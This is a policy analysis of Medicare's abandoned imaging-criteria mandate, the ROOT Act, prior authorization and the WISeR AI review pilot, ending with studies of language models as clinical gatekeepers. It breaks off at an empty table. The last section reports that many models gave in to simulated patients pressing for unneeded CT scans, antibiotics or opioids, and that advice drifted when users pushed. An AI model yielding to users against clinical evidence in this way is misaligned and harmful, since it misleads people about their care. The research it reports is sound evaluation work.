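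CMS estimated that the rule would apply to more than 30 million scans, counting only claims filed by professionals and not those filed by hospitals. If the check had wrongly stopped one claim in 20, it would have blocked payment for 1.5 million properly ordered scans. CMS feared that patients would wait longer for scans and might have to pay for some of them.

The act made the consultation a condition of payment, so CMS had to check for it before paying. An audit after payment could have tolerated more mistakes, because it would not have held up anyone's payment. Commenters on the 2023 proposal suggested folding the program into Medicare's other quality programs, or having the software companies report consultations directly. CMS answered that Congress would have to change the law to allow either.

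### What CMS thought the program would cost

When CMS gave up on enforcement, it republished the estimates it had made two years earlier.

| Item in the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordering clinicians' consultations | $51 million |
| Impact on patients | $55 million |
| Sending the information with the order | $94 million |
| Automated systems to handle the information | $1,851 million |
| Savings to Medicare on advanced imaging | $700 million |

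CMS said in 2023 that these figures were out of date and that Medicare would realize neither the costs nor the savings, but they still show what the agency had expected. The ACR reads the $700 million as an annual saving. If the first three items are also annual and the automated systems are a one-time expense, the annual costs come to $200 million and the program would have paid for itself in just under four years. But clinics, hospitals and patients would have paid most of the costs, while Medicare kept the savings.

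The estimated savings of $700 million look far too high. They are about a sixth of the roughly $4 billion Medicare spent on advanced scans in 2014, while the Aurora trial's data rule out a fall of much more than 5% in high-cost scans. A 5% fall would save $200 million, just enough to cover the annual costs, with nothing left to pay for the automated systems. Spending on scans has probably grown since 2014, which would raise the savings somewhat, but the annual costs would also grow with the number of scans.

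The $51 million estimate for clinicians' time may also be too low. Clinicians told RAND that each order took 3.3 extra minutes. At that rate, 30 million orders a year would take 1.65 million hours, so $51 million would pay about $31 an hour. That might cover a clerk's time but not a doctor's, though 3.3 minutes is probably an overestimate.

### Whether the claims rule or the software was at fault

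The medical societies that fought the program objected mainly to its burden. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology led the opposition. In September 2021, it and about 40 other groups, including the AMA and the American College of Physicians, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee asking for the program's repeal or substantial revision (ASNC, 2021). They argued that the program had become outdated because newer Medicare payment schemes already held clinicians accountable for the resources they used, and that a practice short of staff should not have to invest in another scheme. *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, written for the Texas Medical Association (Freer, 2024), dates the change in payment to a 2015 law.

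RAND's interviews gave good support to the complaint about burden, but the argument about newer schemes is weaker. CMS agreed that these schemes met many of the program's goals, but the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* notes that they do not specifically address advanced imaging, and the societies' 2021 letter offered no evidence that they had reduced unnecessary scans. The societies also had a better argument, since RAND's evaluation and the Aurora trial had both found by 2021 that the software changed little, but their letter mentions neither study.

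Many of the signers represent doctors who order scans, and no radiology society signed. Nuclear cardiologists also earn money from heart scans, which fell 43% during the Brigham's program of software, phone calls and reports. This may explain why the societies preferred repeal to a simpler mandate, though their complaint about burden could still be valid.

In its *Economics Update*, the American College of Radiology acknowledges "significant issues" with processing claims in real time and asks Congress to remove the requirement. But in *Cosponsor the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act*, a leaflet for members of Congress, the college calls the program effective and says that institutions already using the software order more accurately and do fewer unnecessary scans.

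CMS's account of the claims problem supports the ACR's first point. The ACR's second point is only partly right. Scores improved at many institutions, but the Medicare demonstration and the Aurora trial found little or no reduction in scanning. The claims rule explains why the mandate never started, but not how many scans the mandate would have prevented. Medicare's years of testing could not show that either, because nobody lost money by ignoring the software.

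The college has financial reasons both to support and to oppose the software. It licenses its criteria for use in it, and its members would have lost payments under the old claims rule. But radiologists also earn less when doctors order fewer scans, so income alone doesn't explain the college's support. The college also says there are too few radiologists for the work they have.

Groups that had done as Congress asked had the clearest grievance. Some commenters told CMS that they had already spent money and training time on the program. Saha, speaking for the hospital services company Premier in *Statement on CMS' Final CY 2024 Physician Fee Schedule Payment Rule*, accepted that the claims rule was hard to operate but warned that the reversal punished those who had prepared early and would have "a chilling effect" on innovation. CMS encouraged hospitals to keep using the software voluntarily,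 as some had done since long before the act.

### The ROOT Act

In May 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Catherine Cortez Masto (D-Nevada) introduced the *Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act*, S. 1692, to revive the mandate (U.S. Senate, 2025). A House version, H.R. 5737, followed in October (American College of Radiology, 2025).

The bill addresses the claims problem by taking the imaging facility out of the reporting. Doctors would still have to consult approved software, but the software would send a record of each consultation directly to CMS. The facility would only have to put the ordering doctor's identification number on the claim. Medicare would pay for the scan whether or not the doctor had consulted the software, so it would no longer check for a consultation before paying or penalize the facility for the doctor's failure to consult. The bill also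 exempts practices with 15 or fewer ordering clinicians, rural practices in areas short of health professionals, clinical trials, and screening scans such as CT for lung cancer.

It also removes most of the original act's power over doctors. CMS would calculate a "compliance rate" for each doctor, the share of the doctor's orders that involved a consultation. A doctor who consulted the software on all of 100 orders and went ahead with every scan, including 30 rated red, would have a rate of 100%. A colleague who consulted it on 60 of 100 orders and followed all the advice would have a rate of 60%, and CMS might label that colleague "low compliant". The label would have no automatic consequence. CMS would have to study the problem and report to Congress by 2031 on possible remedies, including prior authorization, and Congress would have to pass another law to impose any of them.

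Unlike the 2014 design, the bill would give doctors no reason to enter a false indication to protect the rate, because following the advice does not affect it. An honest override would take a click, as it did at Aurora. But the bill would not improve coverage either, because a consultation counts fully even when no criterion applies. The definition of the rate also still counts claims that name the software, although claims would no longer have to name it. That looks like a leftover from the old act, and CMS would need to work around it.

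The ACR has also promoted the bill as an alternative to prior authorization, according to Radiology Business' *ACR supports bringing back clinical decision support to combat prior authorizations*, but nothing in the bill's text stops private insurers from requiring approval for scans. Meanwhile, CMS is expanding prior authorization in traditional Medicare for some spine, orthopedic and pain procedures, according to *Medicare's mixed message for spine and orthopedic practices* (Eydis, 2026).

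### The $2 billion estimate

Supporters usually say that the bill would save Medicare about $2 billion over ten years. The ACR commissioned the analysis behind this figure, though it calls the analysis "independent". The Moran Company's *The Budgetary Effects of the Modification to Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC)* estimates savings of $2.0 billion for the government and a further $1.4 billion for patients between fiscal years 2024 and 2033. According to TechTarget, the bill's sponsors use a later version, which estimates that the government would save $2.2 billion between 2025 and 2034.

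The consultants began with 2023 data from CareSelect, one company's approved software. They calculated that, without the software, doctors would have ordered $178 million worth of scans rated inappropriate, measured in Medicare charges. They scaled this figure up to cover other companies' products, then reduced it to allow for doctors who switched to a different scan instead of cancelling.

The starting figure is the weak point. The summary of the analysis mentions no comparison with doctors who lacked the software, so the analysis seems to credit the software with every inappropriate order that disappeared. At Aurora, targeted scans fell by about 4% even among clinicians who never saw an alert. The figure may also include orders that went through with a different reason that scored better, which save Medicare nothing.

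Even so, the consultants were more cautious than CMS, which estimated savings of $700 million a year, or $7 billion over a decade. But the consultants' estimate of $200 million a year is close to the largest effect the Aurora data allow, and the real saving could be a small fraction of it.

The Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates decide whether a bill counts as saving money, had not analyzed the ROOT Act by June 2026, according to *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* (Baugh, 2026). Baugh, a lobbyist who advises the imaging managers' association, expected the bill's chances to depend heavily on the office's estimate. In May 2026 the ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, told a House subcommittee that the bill's savings could offset the cost of reforming doctors' pay.

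On July 14 a bipartisan group of physician members of Congress took up the offer by introducing the Patients First Act, which would tie Medicare's fees for doctors more closely to inflation and includes the ROOT Act, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*. Ripon Advance's *Joyce, Murphy join bipartisan group to unveil reform bill* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9693, with 27 original cosponsors.

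The AMA had signed the 2021 letter asking Congress to repeal or revise the program, but in August it endorsed the Patients First Act, which packaged the mandate with a raise for doctors. It justified its support by the need to end yearly cuts in Medicare's fees, so the endorsement is poor evidence that doctors now accept the software. In ASNC's *ACR Wants Congress to Require AUC Consultation*, published before the May hearing, nuclear cardiologists conceded that consulting criteria is better than prior authorization, but they still objected that the approved software might leave out the criteria that cardiologists write for heart scans. RAND had the opposite concern, that only the specialists who perform a procedure would write its guidelines.

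In late November 2026 the American College of Radiology was still asking its members to lobby for the ROOT Act. By early December, neither the ROOT Act nor the Patients First Act had become law. Baugh had thought a vote unlikely before the session that follows the November elections. That session ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. S. 1692 was to take effect on January 1, 2026, a date that has already passed.

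## Records of systems that can refuse: prior authorization and AI review

Medicare's abandoned mandate would have checked only whether a doctor had consulted the software. With prior authorization, the payer reviews the request itself and can refuse to pay. This reduces use more than advice does. In the best studies, use of the services that needed approval fell by 15% to 27%, compared with 6% for targeted scans at Aurora. But none of those studies shows that the care patients lost was unnecessary.

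### Drug plans that demand approval

Insurers that require prior authorization also differ from those that don't in their prices, networks and members' health, so comparing their customers is weak evidence of what prior authorization does. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who needs approval. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) uses age cutoffs in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Children on one side of a birthday need approval for a drug that children on the other side get without it.

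*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of prior authorization using Medicare's random assignment of low-income enrollees to default drug plans. A drug that needs approval in one plan may not need it in another. The requirement cut use of a drug by 26.9%. Of every 1,000 patients who would otherwise have taken it, about 135 took a related drug instead and another 135 took neither.

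Removing the requirements would raise drug spending by $96 per person per year and save $10 in paperwork. The $96 is only 3.6% of drug spending, partly because many drugs need no approval and partly because the substitutes also cost money. Aurora's alerts also had a small overall effect. They cut targeted scans by 6%, which was about 1% of all high-cost scans.

Saving nearly ten dollars for each dollar of paperwork looks like a bargain for the payer. The $96 saved includes drugs that patients went without, whether those drugs were useless or needed, and the $10 spent on paperwork leaves out any time patients waited.

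### Older Medicare programs, and scans

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior approval. In 2023 the requirement covered less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which pays for doctors and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), which invited companies to run a new program, cites two exceptions as grounds for expanding the requirement.

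One Medicare prior authorization program covers a few outpatient procedures that can be cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery and Botox injections. Medicare spent $35 million on them in the last six months of 2023, down from $51 million in the same months of 2019. This is another before-and-after comparison, and traditional Medicare's enrollment fell by about an eighth between 2019 and 2024 as patients moved to private plans. That alone could account for about $6 million of the $16 million decline.

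The other covers repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. It is better evidence because evaluators also looked at what happened to patients. They found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. That is less reassuring about scans, because a patient who loses a ride may find another way to get to the clinic, but a lost scan has no such substitute.

There is less evidence for scans than for drugs, even though insurers have long hired radiology benefit managers to screen requests for them. Rao and Levin's view that these companies help to control inappropriate imaging is consistent with the drug results. But insurers expanded the practice while imaging was slowing for other reasons too, so its effect on scans is hard to isolate.

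The drug study is a reason to expect smaller savings on scans than the number of refusals suggests. If half of the patients who give up one drug take another, some doctors who can't get approval for a CT will presumably order an MRI instead.

### What a reversal rate can show

Critics of prior authorization often point to how many denials insurers reverse. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover many Medicare patients, 82% of appeals fully or partly overturned the denial, according to federal data in Naked Capitalism's *Feds Move to Rein In “Prior Authorization”* (2023). These plans received 35.2 million prior authorization requests in 2021, about 1.5 per enrollee, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Prior Authorization*. The rate ranged from 0.3 at Kaiser Permanente to almost three at Anthem, so insurers largely decide how often doctors must ask for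 approval.

The 82% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and few patients appeal, so it does not measure the share of all denials that were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients or doctors appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 82. Assuming the insurer decided every appeal correctly, 8% of all denials were wrong if every unappealed denial was correct, and 98% were wrong if every unappealed denial was a mistake.

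It is hard to say which end is closer to the truth. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials better founded. But some patients are too ill to pursue an appeal, and some clinics lack the staff to file one. A reversal also may not mean that the reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent a missing test result only after the denial.

The figure does show that a first refusal was seldom final when contested, so some of those who gave up would probably have won. Measuring how often denials are wrong would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

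### How a request passes through WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is the largest public test of AI in this role. CMS started it on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and it is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, some knee and neck surgery, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. It does not cover routine scans.

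In each state a private technology company reviews the requests. The steps are as follows:

1. The provider sends the request and supporting records to the company, directly or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims.
2. The company compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules, usually with the help of software.
3. The company approves or denies the request, normally within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
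4. After a denial, the provider can resubmit the request as many times as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.
5. The provider can also treat the patient without approval and send the bill. Medicare then reviews the claim before paying, which can take weeks or months, and the provider can appeal if Medicare refuses.

A doctor can therefore always go ahead, as with a soft stop, but may not get paid. If the company has denied the request, the doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare may not cover the treatment, so the patient may have to pay for it.

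Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that any recommendation to deny will come from a licensed person, "not a machine". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March for records of the program, doubts that this is enough. It cites research showing that people often follow an AI system's recommendation.

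The rule is at least feasible. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, or about 330 per working day. Seven full-time clinicians could review them at ten minutes each. Judging whether the reviews matter would require knowing how often the clinicians disagreed with the software. A rate near zero could mean that the software was accurate or that the clinicians were approving whatever it produced, and only an audit of the cases could show which.

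*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, describes why critics are nervous about AI review. Several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over algorithms that sharply raised denial rates for care after a hospital stay, often with no human oversight.

### How the companies earn money from a denial

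Medicare covers the costs of the regional contractors that normally review its claims, but WISeR's companies earn a percentage of the money Medicare doesn't spend. For each request that does not lead to a paid claim, CMS gives the company a share of the average payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months. The share can be as high as 20%, EFF says in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

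CMS built in several safeguards. It pays the company only once for the same patient, service and provider within 120 days, however many times the company denies the request. If the provider resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and it takes the money back if the provider later wins an appeal. It also subtracts the share of claims that Medicare used to deny. The companies pay for reviewing every resubmission, so a careless denial can lose them money.

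These rules affect only denials that someone contests. A company keeps its payment for a wrong denial if the doctor and the patient give up.

Audits are supposed to close that gap. CMS checks a sample of decisions against Medicare's rules, and the results feed into a quality score that affects the company's pay. But CMS documents obtained by EFF show that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $2 million from 10,000 correct denials, at $200 each. It also wrongly denies 2,000 requests, and providers get 500 of those denials reversed. The other 1,500 bring in $300,000. A 10% penalty on the total of $2.3 million is $230,000, so the company is still $70,000 ahead, less the cost of handling resubmissions. At that penalty, and ignoring the handling cost, wrong denials are profitable once the ones that aren't reversed add more than a ninth to what the company earns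 from correct denials.

My numbers are invented, and besides imposing the penalty, CMS can withhold all payments or remove a company from the program. Companies do have an incentive to deny requests, but its strength depends on how closely CMS audits them and whether it is willing to drop a contractor.

### Late answers

The early complaints were mostly about waiting. Bill Curry, a cattle rancher in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a back injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that the two trips took him ten hours and he skipped a third appointment that was only for paperwork.

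*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, has the most detailed figures, all from Washington State. At the University of Washington's health system, answers took 15 to 20 days on average in April, and almost 100 patients were waiting for back injections. The state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, asked for an injection in February. The company, Virtix Health, denied the request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after he applied. While he waited, he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise.

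Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the program, and hospitals have an interest in showing that it does harm. Her office also lists approval times of one and three days as "pre-WISeR", but traditional Medicare did not require approval for most of these services then, and the figures match the deadlines that CMS set for the program, according to the report. For many patients, a fairer baseline would be no wait for approval, which makes the added delay slightly longer.

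CMS's own records support the main complaint. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF released in September. In October the group published more than 800 further pages, described by Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, summarizes them:

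| Company | State | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after its deadline had been extended by a month |

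Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan because it had missed its deadlines, according to Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

Much of this came from a bad launch, so we can learn little from it about AI review in general. CMS announced the program only six months before it began. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio still reported patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer, so the problem there was entirely the delay.

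Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Some of the denials may have been wrong, but others could reflect missing documents from clinics new to the process, or real misuse, since CMS chose these services because of misuse. A clinic that submits the same request three times may also be counted three times. In June, lawmakers were still asking CMS for fuller figures (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

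### Whether patients got less care

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first controlled study of WISeR in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the program began through its first six months. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, back injections fell by 15% relative to the other states and the remaining services by about 20%.

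As a check, the researchers looked at services that CMS had planned to include but then left out, and found no significant change. This only mildly supports the conclusion that the approval requirement caused the decline. KFF identifies the postponed services as deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, which together make up less than 1% of spending on the original list, and a comparison based on rare procedures can easily miss a change.

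The decline in back injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Neprash and Barnett suggest that the new process was settling down, that doctors were learning what the companies wanted, or both. Delay could also produce most of that pattern. Suppose doctors would normally give 1,000 injections a quarter, and the program prevents 100 of them and delays the other 900 by an average of 11 days. In the first quarter, about 110 injections are pushed into the second, so doctors give 790, a fall of 21%. In the second quarter, 110 arrive from the first and another 110 are pushed into the third, so doctors give 900, a fall of 10%. The program prevents 10% of injections in both quarters. An average delay of 11 days is plausible, given the waits in Washington.

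The same explanation doesn't work for the other services, where the decline shrank only from 21% to 18%. More of that care may have been lost for good, or waits may have kept getting longer.

The study also can't separate the effect of refusals from that of paperwork. It counts Ohio among the six program states, although the company there had said it would approve everything at first. If use fell there too, patients lost care without anyone refusing it. A breakdown by state would help separate the two effects.

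Paperwork could filter out the least useful care without a reviewer having to judge it, because a doctor who thinks an injection matters will fill in the form, while one ordering it out of habit may not bother. But it also filters out patients whose clinics are short of staff. Hospitals in Washington hired people to handle the requests, which a small practice may not be able to afford.

Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, views the result more favorably because CMS chose services widely considered low-value, though he concedes that some patients might benefit from them. Neprash says the key question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and that the study cannot yet show which it was.

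### How much money is at stake

KFF found that the services on WISeR's original list cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, or 5.3% of Part B spending, up from $2.4 billion in 2019. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the 2024 total, and rising prices caused most of the growth in spending on them. Their average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Prior authorization can stop a treatment but doesn't lower its price. On the day WISeR started, CMS also introduced a fixed national rate for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

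The other services cost about $2 billion a year nationally, and the six states have about a fifth of the patients, so the program could affect roughly $400 million of that spending. A fall of 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million a year, before subtracting payments to the companies and clinics' spending on the extra work. KFF expected the first year's impact to be modest, and the *JAMA* results don't change that.

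The program may grow, however. A June 2025 CMS planning document, which EFF obtained, lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. CMS chose the first 13 services partly because patients could safely wait for them, which is not true of everything on that list. The doctor who gives a back injection usually also decided on it, so a refusal costs the person who made the decision. A refused MRI would mainly cost the imaging facility, not the doctor who ordered it, which was one of the objections to the 2014 mandate.

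Congress has come close to stopping the program. The House Appropriations Committee voted in June 2026 to bar spending on it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Days later, lawmakers advanced limits on prior authorization in private Medicare plans, according to Eydis. When asked why Medicare was adding prior authorization while the administration pressed insurers to cut it, a CMS spokesman told KFF Health News that both efforts "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

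In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. Opponents get another chance when the stopgap law that now funds the government expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Exempting doctors with clean records

CMS planned to introduce an exemption, often called a gold card, during 2026. In its request for applications, it proposed to exempt a provider if companies approved at least 90% of the provider's requests over an assessment period, and to withdraw the exemption if the provider's later claims broke the rules. It chose 90% instead of 100% to allow for honest mistakes.

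Exempting doctors whose requests nearly always pass would also benefit the companies, which have to pay for the reviews but earn nothing from approvals.

The threshold works badly for doctors who make few requests. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 85% of the time, below the 90% standard, has a 54% chance of getting at least nine of ten requests approved and winning an exemption. With 100 requests, the chance of reaching 90 approvals falls to about 10%. A doctor who deserves approval 95% of the time has a 9% chance of missing the exemption with ten requests. CMS would need to set a minimum number of requests, but then the small practices that find the paperwork hardest could not qualify for an exemption.

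It also matters whether the 90% refers to the first decision on each request or the final one. If first decisions count, few providers in Washington would have qualified in early 2026, because Virtix was denying more than half of all requests. If final decisions count, a clinic with enough staff could resubmit requests until it qualified.

WISeR also has a loophole like the one RAND noticed in the Medicare demonstration. Asking for approval is optional, so a doctor could submit only the requests likely to be approved and treat the other patients without asking. Those patients' claims would be reviewed before payment, but they would not lower the approval rate unless CMS counted them.

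### AI on both sides of a request

Insurers have taken up AI quickly. CMS cites a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states in which 92% were using AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. That figure includes insurers that only planned to explore the technology, and those using AI were not necessarily using it to deny care.

It is much less clear how often doctors use AI to write requests and appeals. The tools exist, and CMS counted more than 30 companies selling technology for reviewing care or getting claims paid. CMS also asked WISeR's bidders to improve the process for providers as well as Medicare, and barred them from selling providers anything in return for an approval.

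If paperwork helps deter doctors from making requests, software that does the paperwork will weaken that deterrent. In the drug study, the requirements saved $96 per person and cost $10 in paperwork. If AI halved the paperwork cost, it would save $5 per person, but additional drug requests would cancel that saving if they brought back just over 5% of the lost spending. Some of the restored care might be worth having. Payers could respond by asking for more documents, but AI would write those too.

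AI could make requests more accurate. In the headache study, doctors often left facts that justified the scan off the order form, and software that drafts a request from the patient's chart could include them. The same software could also suggest wording that makes a doubtful case fit the rule. In the model of misreporting, that would make it easier to get past a hard stop dishonestly.

The effect on appeals may be larger. In the example of 1,000 denials, nobody contested 900. If AI made appeals take almost no effort, doctors could contest all 900, and the reversal rate would start to reflect how often denials are wrong. WISeR's companies would lose their payment for every wrong denial that a doctor got reversed.

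## Experiments with language models as gatekeepers

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could also advise on requests for care or refuse them. In theory they suit the job better than the software hospitals have used so far, because they can read a reason in the doctor's own words, search the patient's record and explain a refusal. Researchers have tested some of these abilities, nearly always on written or simulated cases. The models match cases to criteria fairly well, but many abandon correct advice when the user keeps asking for something else. No published trial appears to have measured whether a language model changes what doctors order.

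### Reading the reason a doctor types

The software in the Medicare demonstration left most orders unrated, partly because it could rate only orders whose reason for the scan was on a fixed list. Hospitals began working on this problem before they had modern language models. In February 2020 the University of Virginia's health system added an AI tool that suggested matching entries from the list, based on the reason a doctor typed and the patient's age, sex and recorded problems. Gish and colleagues (2021) studied its first three months, when clinicians placed 40,053 orders for advanced scans and used the tool for 23,580 of them.

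According to the American College of Radiology's *Streamlining Clinical Decision Support* (2021), the tool made at least one suggestion for 91.7% of typed orders. Kalra and colleagues instead describe this figure, the study's best known, as the share of orders the tool predicted correctly. Clinicians accepted a suggestion in 57.7% of the cases where it made one, so the tool found an acceptable reason for about 53% of typed orders. The college also reports that 21.3% of clinicians left the process before the software could score their scan.

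Ridley reports in *Clinicians may prefer imaging clinical decision support with AI* that the software gave a red rating to 7.4% of orders entered through the AI tool and 10.9% of orders entered the old way. Clinicians chose which method to use, so the two sets of orders may have differed from the start. A short menu of suggestions could also make it easier for clinicians to pick whichever reason scores best.

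Similar tools helped elsewhere but left many orders unrated. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support software gets a helping hand from AI* reports that the share of orders with a score rose from 31.8% to 50.9% at the University of Pennsylvania. For more than a third of the orders that still had only typed text, users said the list contained no suitable reason. A model that reads typed text better would not help with those orders, because the criteria are missing.

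### Matching cases to the criteria

Language models have since made the reading step much more flexible. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases*, collected one-sentence descriptions of patients, such as a smoker in his forties with four months of cough and breathlessness. They asked six models to choose which of the ACR's 224 topics fitted each patient. An ordinary program then looked up the scans the ACR recommends for that topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right scans far more often this way than when it recommended them directly.

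The researchers dropped 719 of their initial 2,513 descriptions (29%) because the ACR had no guidance on the patient's complaint. In a hospital, orders for many such patients would go unrated, however well the model could read.

The researchers then compared the models with the doctors who had treated 117 real emergency patients. The criteria recommended 58.0% of the scans Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered and 39.3% of those the doctors ordered. The figure for Llama 3, an open model, was 61.5%, though its lead over the doctors could be chance. Claude also ordered more scans than the doctors, 1.83 per patient compared with 1.41. It ordered a scan for about eight patients who needed none, and the doctors did so for about nine, so on this sample it was no better at finding patients who could go without.

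The test was also poorly suited to measuring that skill. Most ACR topics cover several kinds of patient, and the researchers kept one typical kind for each. For suspected lung clots, they kept high-risk patients, who should have a CT. They left out low- or intermediate-risk patients with a normal D-dimer blood test, who should have no scan. A model could therefore get full marks by recognizing that a doctor suspected a clot, without deciding whether the patient needed the scan, which is the question the Brigham's tool addressed.

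Other tests give very different scores. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (Pambudi and Menolascina, 2025) required a model to name exactly the set of scans that the ACR rates "usually appropriate". GPT-4.1 did this in 14% of cases on its own and in 81% when a search program first gave it the ten most relevant guideline entries. Another language model had written the test cases by rephrasing the ACR's own scenarios, so every case had a matching criterion. Applied Radiology's *AI Outperforms Clinicians in Imaging Decisions, Study Shows* (2025) describes a study of 120 scenarios in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.3% on those drawn from the ACR criteria and did better than clinicians on some harder ones.

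The range from 14% to 98% reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But higher scores would not fix test questions that assume the patient needs a scan. In *Can ChatGPT and Gemini justify brain CT referrals?*, a sample prompt asked for the two most appropriate imaging examinations for a patient, which left no room to answer that none was needed.

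The right answer also depends on whose guideline the researchers use. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* draws on 30 guidelines from 18 professional societies in which American and foreign bodies gave conflicting advice on whether, when or how to scan. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that doctors at large teaching hospitals may weigh benefits and costs differently from the ACR. The doctors' score of 39.3% therefore measures their agreement with the ACR, and some of their departures from it may have been good decisions.

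### Holding to advice when the user insists

A gatekeeper has to stick to its answer when the user doesn't like it. Language models often fail to do this and agree with the user against the evidence, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is training that rewards answers people approve of.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models in the role of emergency doctors. Another model played a patient who kept pressing, through ten exchanges, for care that guidelines advise against: a CT for an ordinary migraine-type headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a recent back strain. Each tested model had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The models agreed to 44.0% of the CT requests, 37.9% of the antibiotic requests and 27.2% of the opioid requests.

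Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini refused all 75 patients, while Mistral Medium 3.1 granted every request. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of the CTs. Peng and colleagues suspect that models underrate the harms of scans because those harms are delayed and uncertain, whereas an opioid overdose is vivid and widely discussed. Developers may also have trained models specifically to be careful with opioids. Either way, a model's good record on dangerous drugs is no evidence that it will refuse an unnecessary scan.

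Two practicing physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the automatic scoring. The simulation was a harder test than most clinics, since few real patients would argue for ten rounds without changing their minds. Each type of request involved only one invented patient, so the 44% applies to one headache case, not to scans in general.

That result isn't comparable to the rate at which doctors override alerts, because the simulated doctors could refuse a scan and the software in the Medicare demonstration could not. Clinicians in the demonstration kept 93% of the orders that the software rated inappropriate, while the simulated doctors turned down 56% of the CT requests. A language model with the final say would be a hard stop, and even a fairly sycophantic one would block more scans than an alert does.

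Newer models have the same weakness. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 450 cases written from clinical guidelines on the care of children, older adults and animals. A simulated parent, adult child or pet owner asked for advice, then followed up for up to four more turns. This person stated no preference in some conversations and wanted a clinically worse option in others. The table shows how often a model's advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn, counting only cases where its first answer to a neutral request was appropriate.

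| Model | Appropriate first answer | Became inappropriate, no stated preference | Became inappropriate, user wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
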